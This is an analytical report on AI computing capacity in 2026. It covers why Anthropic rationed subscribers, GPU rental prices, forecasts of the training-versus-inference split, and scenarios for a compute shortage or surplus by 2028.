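Developers could have run short of compute because they kept chips for R&D, because demand jumped, or because new capacity arrived late. More than one of these causes can apply to the same company, and the public evidence on each is incomplete.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Developers kept chips for R&D | R&D's share of chips holds steady or rises while users face limits | Anthropic's spending for the first half of 2026 |
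| Demand jumped | Use grows much faster than the developer planned, while its new capacity opens on time | Revenue and token counts, but no internal forecasts |
| Capacity arrived late | Sites open after the dates in the developer's contracts | Missed dates at some individual sites |

The evidence for a jump in demand is strong. Parekh's *AI: Anthropic's AI Compute Constraints throttling growth* quotes a news report that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion by April. Dario Amodei called the company's "80-times growth" "too hard to handle". The 80-times figure must be an annual rate, since revenue had a little more than tripled in three or four months. Compute could not keep up. Even if Anthropic's power grew fourfold in 2026, as some outside analysts expected, it would take about ten months to grow as much as revenue had.

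Demand was rising elsewhere too. Weekly token use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, quadrupled between January and March. But some of Anthropic's new demand came from OpenAI's users. PCWorld's *Claude’s sudden surge in users is slowing it down for everyone* (2026) linked the peak-hour limits to people who left ChatGPT after the Pentagon blacklisted Claude in favour of OpenAI's product. That would help explain why OpenAI could promise to double its limits just as Anthropic was reducing its own. OpenAI also had more compute, so the spring shortage of chips for chatbots and coding tools was much worse at Anthropic than at OpenAI.

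It is harder to judge whether late capacity caused the shortage, because a developer can run short even when every site opens on schedule. In May Anthropic listed nearly 1 GW that Amazon would add by the end of 2026 and a 5 GW agreement with Google and Broadcom that would start to deliver in 2027. The agreed dates were themselves too late to meet the demand in March. Amodei had ordered cautiously for fear of bankruptcy, and according to Axios was prepared to lose some customers in the short term. Anthropic's shortage therefore seems to have come more from ordering too little than from late construction, although power and equipment delays limited how quickly it could correct the mistake.

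Suppliers could have the same effect as a late building if they kept chips for their own use. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent chips to Anthropic and also compete with it. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors that these suppliers might "prioritize their own compute needs". If one did, its research could reduce the service Anthropic's users get, and no breakdown of Anthropic's own compute would show this.

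As far as outsiders can tell, R&D did not suddenly expand in March, so it probably did not trigger the shortage. But Anthropic seems to have protected R&D's compute. Serving's share of the company's compute seems to have fallen from 40–50% in 2025 to less than a third in the first half of 2026, so R&D's share probably rose in the same half-year that Anthropic was limiting subscribers. The comparison is rough, partly because the 2026 figure includes some weeks after the SpaceX deal.

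A rough calculation suggests that Anthropic could have avoided the peak-hour limits by accepting slower research. It had about 1.4 GW at the end of 2025. If two thirds of that went to R&D, moving a third of the R&D chips would have given customers another 300 MW, as much as all of Colossus 1. By spring the company's fleet had grown, so it would have needed to move a smaller fraction, and perhaps only for six hours on weekdays.

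The surge in demand best explains when the shortage began, but subscribers felt it partly because Anthropic gave priority to research. Training caused the shortage only in the sense that Anthropic had other chips it chose not to use for customers. That was a serious choice, but not obviously the wrong one for users, who also benefit when the next model arrives sooner.

### Has any developer cut research to serve customers?

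No public evidence shows a frontier developer permanently cutting its R&D to serve its own customers. The closest case is Anthropic, which schedules training around peak hours to save money, according to a single unnamed source quoted by Axios. That shifts research to other hours but may not reduce the total.

SpaceX did give up chips it had used for training, but they went to serve Anthropic's customers rather than its own. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble connecting Colossus 1 to its other data centres because of delays between the sites and mismatched chips. The site was therefore worth less to SpaceX for research than its size suggests, and the high rent made it easier to decide to rent it out.

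The closure of Sora is better evidence of a product losing compute to research. Altman said OpenAI closed it because the company had to "concentrate our compute" on the next generation of "automated researchers and companies", according to Boing Boing's *OpenAI pulls plug on Sora after realizing it built a money incinerator*. If those researchers are agents for OpenAI's own laboratory, compute moved from serving users to R&D. But OpenAI may also plan to sell them, and Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) treated the closure mainly as a move towards business customers. Either way, Sora was an easy product to cut because it was unprofitable and losing users.

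In September, OpenAI closed its $200-a-month subscription to new customers ten days before it paused its largest training work, and it paused that work only because of a security incident. During those ten days it turned away paying customers, although it could probably have used some of the training chips to serve them.

### Paying to avoid more rationing

By the third quarter Anthropic was spending heavily to avoid another shortage. Compute and infrastructure rose from 48% to 58% of its revenue, according to Makhana Mornings' *Anthropic results put compute contracts in focus* (2026), largely because it spent $5 billion on short-term contracts. Its adjusted operating margin, which excludes stock-based pay and some charitable charges, fell from 19% to 15%. Anthropic's caution had led to lower limits for subscribers in the spring, but shareholders now bore its cost, at least for the part of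 the expensive compute that served customers.

Anthropic is trying to replace these contracts with cheaper, longer ones. Between May and October it signed deals for up to $120.5 billion of SpaceX compute through 2029. It has also started a programme, Anthropic Direct, in which partners find the land and power and manage the data centres, while Anthropic leases the capacity. The first five-year leases will cost $125.2 billion. By November, the company's total spending commitments were about $895 billion, mostly for compute and infrastructure.

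Lenders have been willing to finance the construction. Epoch AI counts roughly $35 billion of debt for Google chips that Anthropic will use and $15.2 billion of loans for data centres with 1.43 GW of IT power. It concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute. This should help users in 2027 and later, but it doesn't add capacity for customers who reach a limit today.

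Rents for older chips were still high in October. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that smaller cloud companies were renting out the H100 at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53. Long-term contracts had cost $1.30 to $1.60 an hour in August 2025. Short rentals usually cost more than long-term contracts, but a four-year-old chip would normally have become much cheaper by October.

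### Falling rents in November

SpaceX made the first substantial price cut. In late November, SemiAnalysis told clients that SpaceX had reduced the hourly rent for small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips from about $15 per chip to between $10 and $12. The new price is roughly what SpaceX charges its biggest customers, according to *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026), a news report reposted on a Chinese stock forum. Google's contract with SpaceX, which works out at about $11.50 an hour per chip, confirms this. Small customers had been paying extra to get any chips at all, and most of that premium has now gone.

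Other rents fell too. The table combines prices from the data company Ornn with later readings in EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), which may use a slightly different method. The B200 and B300 are Blackwell chips, and the H200 is a version of the H100 with more memory.

| Chip | Autumn peak | Price per hour around 23 November | Fall from peak | Price per hour on 28 November |
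|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | Mid-October | $10.87 | 24% | $10.85 |
| B200 | 8 November | $9.07 | 8.8% | $9.52 |
| H200 | 11 November | $6.53 | 16% | Up over the week |

These falls are only a few weeks old, and rents for two of the three chips had recovered slightly by the end of the month. SemiAnalysis saw rents still rising a few weeks before its note. The indexes are more reliable for the direction of rents than for their level, because they probably cover different kinds of contract. The H200's price is more than twice the October figure for the H100, a much bigger gap than the extra memory seems to justify.

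Anthropic has also decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200s, according to 自由時報's *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026). If these use about as much power as H100s, they need roughly 73 MW, just over 1% of the 5 to 6 GW that analysts expected Anthropic to have by the end of the year. The decision fits Anthropic's plan to replace expensive short-term compute and does not prove that it has too many chips. SpaceX is offering the H200s for early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23% below the current price, so it apparently expects rents to keep falling.

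Weaker demand may have contributed to the easing. Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, compared with 144% in the second. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models were weaker compared with OpenAI's, and perhaps to a seasonal lull, and predicts faster growth in the fourth quarter. If so, some of the easing at Anthropic could be temporary, or could have come from customers moving to OpenAI, which now needs chips to serve them. *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (Parekh, 2026) adds that new restrictions on Chinese companies' remote use of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia may free more capacity for American developers.

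Elon Musk disputed the impression that SpaceX's chips were losing value. He said on 28 November that the company's average rent was rising because some tightly connected clusters were becoming more expensive, even though groups of about 5,000 chips or fewer were becoming cheaper, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026). Musk has an interest in saying so, but if his claim is true, chips for serving customers were getting easier to find while chips for large-scale training remained scarce, since small clusters are enough for serving and the largest training runs need tightly connected ones.

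## What would different divisions leave for deployed services in 2028?

In most published forecasts, inference overtakes training before 2030. OpenAI's financial plans, by contrast, allocate about two thirds of its compute spending to training. Both could be right, because they define training differently and cover different companies.

### What forecasters expect

JLL thinks inference could overtake training in 2027. McKinsey's *The future of AI workloads* projects that worldwide demand for training capacity will grow from 23.1 GW in 2025 to 62.2 GW in 2030, while demand for inference capacity will grow from 20.9 GW to 93.3 GW. Inference would then make up 60% of AI capacity, and training would take 35% of the AI capacity added over the five years. If both grew at steady rates, inference would draw level with training as early as 2026 and make up 55% of AI capacity in 2028.

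Schneider Electric, which makes power and cooling equipment, projects a much higher share in its median case, with inference at 85% of AI's load by 2028. Bain's *AI Data Center Forecast* (2026) describes inference as the new "center of gravity" and hyperscalers as choosier about new sites, particularly for training, but does not estimate the split.

EPRI did not give a number either, but in August 2025 it argued against a major shift in the near term, based on Epoch AI's argument for roughly equal spending and the likelihood that several very large training runs will be under way at any time. It also cites company figures from 2022 papers. Inference took 60% of the energy Google used for machine learning. At Facebook, inference took 70% of AI power capacity, training 20% and experiments 10%, though these figures may predate the company's work on very large language models.

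OpenAI's plans are the best evidence of what a frontier developer intends. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* summarises internal documents from early 2026, which Muppidi and Palazzolo first reported in *OpenAI Boosts Revenue Forecasts, Predicts $111 Billion More Cash Burn Through 2030*. OpenAI expected to spend $665 billion on training and running models through 2030, nearly $440 billion of it on training. For 2027, it planned for about $65 billion of training spending and $62 billion of revenue. It expected future gross margins of 52 to 67%. At those margins, running models in 2027 would cost $20 to $30 billion, and training would take 69 to 76% of its compute spending.

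| Forecaster | Date | Forecast | Definition | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JLL | 2026 | Inference could overtake training in 2027 | All AI; inference means the use of applications | Property firm's market outlook |
| McKinsey | December 2025 | Inference is 60% of AI capacity in 2030 | All AI; inference seems to mean serving | Consultancy's model of data-centre demand |
| Schneider Electric | – | Inference is 85% of AI load by 2028 | All AI; treatment of R&D unclear | Median case |
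| EPRI | August 2025 | No major shift in the near term | All AI; experiments separate from training and inference | Theory and older company figures |
| OpenAI, in The Decoder | Early 2026 | Training is 66% of compute spending through 2030 | One company; training seems to mean R&D | Internal financial plan |

Several of these forecasters have a commercial interest in predicting that inference will grow, because that suggests steady demand that will outlast any one training run. JLL earns fees from data-centre property, Schneider sells the equipment, and McKinsey and Bain advise the companies that build and finance data centres. JLL also expects inference to spread work from central clusters to regional hubs, which would mean more sites to lease. OpenAI had a different reason for optimism, since it needed investors to fund its plans. Those plans keep changing, and its forecast of the cash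 it would burn in 2028 rose from about $11 billion in early 2025 to $47 billion that autumn and $85 billion in early 2026.

Differences in definition probably explain more of the disagreement than sales motives do. JLL ties inference to revenue from applications, and McKinsey ties it to sites near cities, which allow fast replies, so both seem to mean serving. Neither says whether inference includes the text that models generate during reinforcement learning. If R&D used 60% of AI compute and a third of that went to generating text, counting that third as inference would bring inference to 60%, McKinsey's figure for 2030. Schneider's 85% is harder to reconcile with developers' accounts. If R&D used half of all AI compute, text generation would have to take up 70% of R&D compute for inference to reach 85%.

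The industry-wide forecasts also cover recommender systems, image models and many smaller companies, which may do much less R&D than OpenAI. The worldwide split therefore depends partly on who uses the compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic had 15 to 20% of the world's compute in operation at the end of 2025. In its simple illustration, the two companies quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples, which would give them 36 to 47% by the end of 2028. If R&D took 65% of their compute and 35% of everyone else's, R&D's share of the world's compute would rise from about 40% to between 46 and 49%, without any company changing its own division.

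### How much new capacity would serving get?

A simple formula gives the new capacity left for serving:

S = C × d × a × (1 − t)

If 30 GW of capacity is planned, 80% of it opens on time, and 80% of what opens is used for AI, AI gets 19.2 GW. Deployed services would gain 13.4 GW if R&D takes 30% of that AI capacity, 9.6 GW if it takes 50%, and 3.8 GW if it takes 80%.

Published figures can supply some of these inputs. McKinsey's projection implies that AI takes 82% of added capacity, close to the illustrative 0.8. For t, McKinsey's figures give 35% and OpenAI's plan gives 66%.

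There is no good source for d. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a reading of Anthropic's contracts, comes closest. It reports that about $213.8 billion of the company's commitments can be terminated or depend on a supplier's financing, buildings or approvals. If these are part of the roughly $895 billion total, they make up 24% of it. Anthropic expects to pay only $4.3 billion of them by the end of September 2027, so the risk falls almost entirely on later capacity. Because capacity under these contracts can still arrive on time, and capacity under unconditional contracts can be late, the table keeps d at 0.8 as an assumption.

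The last column starts instead from the 60 to 80 GW of AI capacity likely to open over 2027 and 2028. That range already allows for delays and excludes non-AI data centres, so only the last part of the formula applies.

| R&D's share of new AI capacity | Where the share comes from | Serving's gain from 30 GW planned | Serving's gain from 60–80 GW opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | McKinsey's forecast for 2025 to 2030 | 12.8 GW | 39–52 GW |
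| 50% | An even split | 9.8 GW | 30–40 GW |
| 66% | OpenAI's plan through 2030 | 6.7 GW | 20–27 GW |
| 80% | An illustrative high case | 3.9 GW | 12–16 GW |

R&D's share of new compute can change sharply from year to year. According to Epoch AI, R&D took 74% of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 but only about a third of the increase in 2025, which left that year's total split roughly evenly between R&D and other uses. For 2026, OpenAI planned to spend $32 billion on training, and its president expected total compute spending of $50 billion. Those figures would give R&D about 70% of the 2026 increase, roughly twice its share of the 2025 increase.

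The swing may be smaller than this, because R&D may have taken more than half in 2025. TechSpot reports that $10.59 billion of OpenAI's R&D spending that year went to Microsoft, while OpenAI's cost of revenue was $7.5 billion. If both sums were entirely for compute, R&D took about 59% of the total. Anthropic's split has changed less. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, which puts R&D at 60%. According to Downing, R&D took more than two thirds in the first half of 2026.

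### Adding the chips already running

The formula covers only new capacity, but users will also have the chips that serve them now. Including those chips makes the outlook for serving much less dependent on R&D's share:

Growth in serving compute = growth in total compute × (serving's new share ÷ serving's old share)

Epoch AI found that the world's AI compute grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. Two more years at that rate would make it 6.8 times as large. If serving's share fell from 50% to 25% over those two years, serving compute would still grow 3.4-fold, even though R&D would take 79% of the added compute.

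The compute used for serving would stop growing only if every added chip went to R&D. Serving's share would then fall to 7.4%, leaving R&D with about 93% of the whole fleet. For a developer that starts with only a third of its compute in serving, as Anthropic roughly did in early 2026, R&D's share at that point would be 95%.

Growth of 6.8-fold looks optimistic because data-centre construction may limit it. If AI capacity rises from about 50 GW at the end of 2026 to between 110 and 130 GW at the end of 2028, power grows 2.2- to 2.6-fold. If the fleet's average efficiency improves as fast as that of new chips, each gigawatt will also provide 1.7 to 2 times as much compute. Total compute would then grow 3.7- to 5.2-fold. With 4.4-fold growth, near the middle of that range, serving would have 2.2 times as much compute as before even if its share halved. It would have less than before only if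 R&D's share exceeded 89%.

Operators might ease that limit by fitting more servers into the same buildings. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) found that even demanding training jobs averaged no more than 76% of an H100 server's rated power.

OpenAI's plans show how serving can grow while R&D takes most of the compute. The company had 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, about half of it for serving, and expected a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, which Epoch AI interprets as perhaps 12. If R&D then takes 69 to 76%, as the spending plan implies, serving has 2.9 to 3.7 GW, three to four times as much as in 2025. Because the chips would also be more efficient, serving compute would grow about five- to eightfold. OpenAI evidently thought this minority of its chips could serve a much larger business, since it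 planned for revenue to grow 4.7-fold over the same two years, from $13.1 billion to $62 billion.

### How does that compare with demand?

Demand may grow much faster than OpenAI planned at the start of 2026. According to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026), OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue rose from $30 billion to $105 billion by August, a rate of 7.5-fold a year. It had grown 3.1-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. Anthropic's growth slowed to 47% in the third quarter, which is equivalent to 4.7-fold a year.

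Fivefold annual growth therefore still looks like a fair central estimate for demand. Over two years, demand would grow 25-fold at that rate, 14-fold at the slower rate of Google's API traffic (3.8-fold a year), and 100-fold at the tenfold annual growth seen in token counts up to spring 2026.

These estimates of demand growth are far above the growth in serving compute, but better memory and networking also add to serving capacity. Gains of 40% a year from these improvements would double capacity over two years. If total compute grew 6.8-fold and were divided evenly, serving capacity would then grow about 13-fold. That almost matches the slowest estimate of demand growth, but is only about half of what would be needed if demand grew fivefold a year.

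Taking chips from research would not reliably close the gap. If developers stopped all R&D and used every chip to serve users, capacity for users would grow about 26-fold, which is barely enough for demand that grows fivefold a year, and developers would produce no new models.

The rest has to come from software and smaller models that produce each useful answer with less compute. To meet fivefold demand growth, they would have to raise output per chip by about 38% a year with an even division, or by about 94% a year if serving's share fell to 25%. Both rates are much slower than the 13-fold annual fall in the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score. But the average answer gets cheaper much more slowly than that, because many users move to more capable models instead of taking the saving.

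The next table compares the inputs. The last column shows how much the ratio of demand to capacity at the end of 2028 changes when each input moves from one end of its range to the other.

| Input | Range | Effect on the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in demand | 3.8- to 10-fold a year | 6.9 times |
| Gains from software and smaller models | None to a doubling each year | 4.0 times |
| Gains from memory and networking | None to 77% a year | 3.1 times |
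| Serving's share at the end of 2028 | 25 to 50% | 2.0 times |
| Growth in total compute | 3.7- to 6.8-fold over two years | 1.8 times |

Demand growth affects the ratio most, mainly because an error in the annual rate compounds over two years, while an error in serving's share counts only once. The ranges are partly a matter of judgement, and the one for software is a guess. But even if serving's share could be anywhere from 20 to 70%, the ratio would vary only by a factor of 3.5, half the factor for demand growth.

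### The same division can leave too little or too much

Both cases below start with supply and demand roughly balanced at the end of 2026. They assume that serving's share of compute falls from 50% to 35%, close to what OpenAI's plan implies, and that software and smaller models raise output per chip by 50% a year. They differ only in how fast total compute and demand grow.

| Change over two years | Shortage | Surplus |
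|---|---|---|
| Total compute | × 4.4 | × 6.8 |
| Serving's share, from 50% to 35% | × 0.7 | × 0.7 |
| Memory and networking | × 2.0 | × 2.0 |
| Software and smaller models | × 2.25 | × 2.25 |
| Serving capacity | × 14 | × 21 |
| Demand at today's prices | × 25 (fivefold a year) | × 9 (threefold a year) |
| Demand ÷ capacity | 1.8 | 0.4 |

### What a shortage would mean for users

In the shortage case, people want 1.8 times as much output as developers can supply. If every 1% rise in price reduced use by 1%, prices would have to be about 84% higher than otherwise for demand to match supply. If customers were less sensitive to price, as companies that depend on coding agents might be, prices would have to rise more.

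Going by the events of 2026, developers would rely more on limits than on prices, and subscribers and free users would bear most of the shortage. If customers who pay by the token account for 40% of demand and get everything they ask for, they would use nearly three quarters of the capacity. Everyone else would get about a quarter of what they wanted, because developers would tighten limits, reduce thinking per answer or close sign-ups.

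A single developer can get around a shortage by buying chips at short notice. OpenAI did this in 2025, when demand for ChatGPT and its API exceeded its forecasts. The Decoder reports that its inference costs quadrupled and its adjusted gross margin fell from 40% to 33%, instead of rising to the planned 46%. Such purchases do little to relieve a worldwide shortage, because the chips one company rents are no longer available to another. In April, Axios concluded that even record spending by the hyperscalers was not buying enough compute to meet demand.

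Developers could also move chips from research to serving. Meeting all the demand in this example would raise serving's share of the fleet from 35% to 64% and cut R&D's from 65% to 36%. Developers would probably move some of those chips, since unserved customers would be willing to pay more. But a developer that cut its research by nearly half while its rivals did not would risk having a worse model a year later, so each has reason to wait for the others to cut first.

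Anthropic could run short of computing capacity well before 2028 if SpaceX ended their two agreements. At full delivery, these will cost Anthropic about $3.1 billion a month, nearly as much as its entire monthly compute bill in the third quarter of 2026. Cape Fear Advisors notes that either side can end them before the long-term capacity meant to replace them arrives. SpaceX could give notice from January 2027 on one agreement and from March on the other, which could leave Anthropic without the chips by the end of May. SpaceX would have most reason to do this when chips were scarce and another customer offered more, which is also when Anthropic would find them hardest to replace.

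### What a surplus would mean for users

In the surplus case, customers would want only about 43% of what the serving chips can produce if prices stayed at today's level. Demand growth of threefold a year would be slower than any recent measurement, but it is possible. JLL's forecast depends on rapid adoption of applications "that don't yet exist at scale". Businesses may also take longer to reorganise their work around agents than developers take to install chips.

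Prices would fall. Developers must pay for reserved chips whether or not anyone uses them, so selling another answer is worthwhile at any price above the small extra cost of producing it. If use rose by 1% for every 1% cut in price, prices would have to fall by about 57% to bring all the chips into use. Subscribers could expect higher usage limits and longer thinking by default, and free users could get models that developers now keep for paying customers. A surplus could still be uneven, with long waits for one popular new model while chips at other companies stood idle.

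Developers would suffer first. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, warns that Anthropic's cloud commitments could squeeze its margins if demand slows, since its customers can leave at any time. One group of its longer-term contracts requires it to pay $29.2 billion in 2027 and $44.4 billion in 2028. If revenue stayed at the third-quarter pace of about $68 billion a year, the 2028 payments would take 65% of it, a larger share than the company's entire compute bill took in that quarter. Price cuts would raise that share further. OpenAI would be even more exposed, because it expected to burn $85 billion in 2028 even if sales grew as planned.

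Anthropic could end the SpaceX agreements at 90 days' notice, saving up to $37 billion a year, and might also be able to drop some of the conditional contracts. The chips it gave up would then go to other companies or stand idle, and builders would start fewer data centres. Cheap service in 2028 could therefore be followed by slower growth in capacity around 2030.

Developers would probably use many of the unsold chips for research. In this example, R&D would have to take about 85% of the fleet before serving capacity was as tight as it was at the end of 2026. A high R&D share in 2028 could therefore result from weak demand, with users getting all the compute they were willing to pay for.
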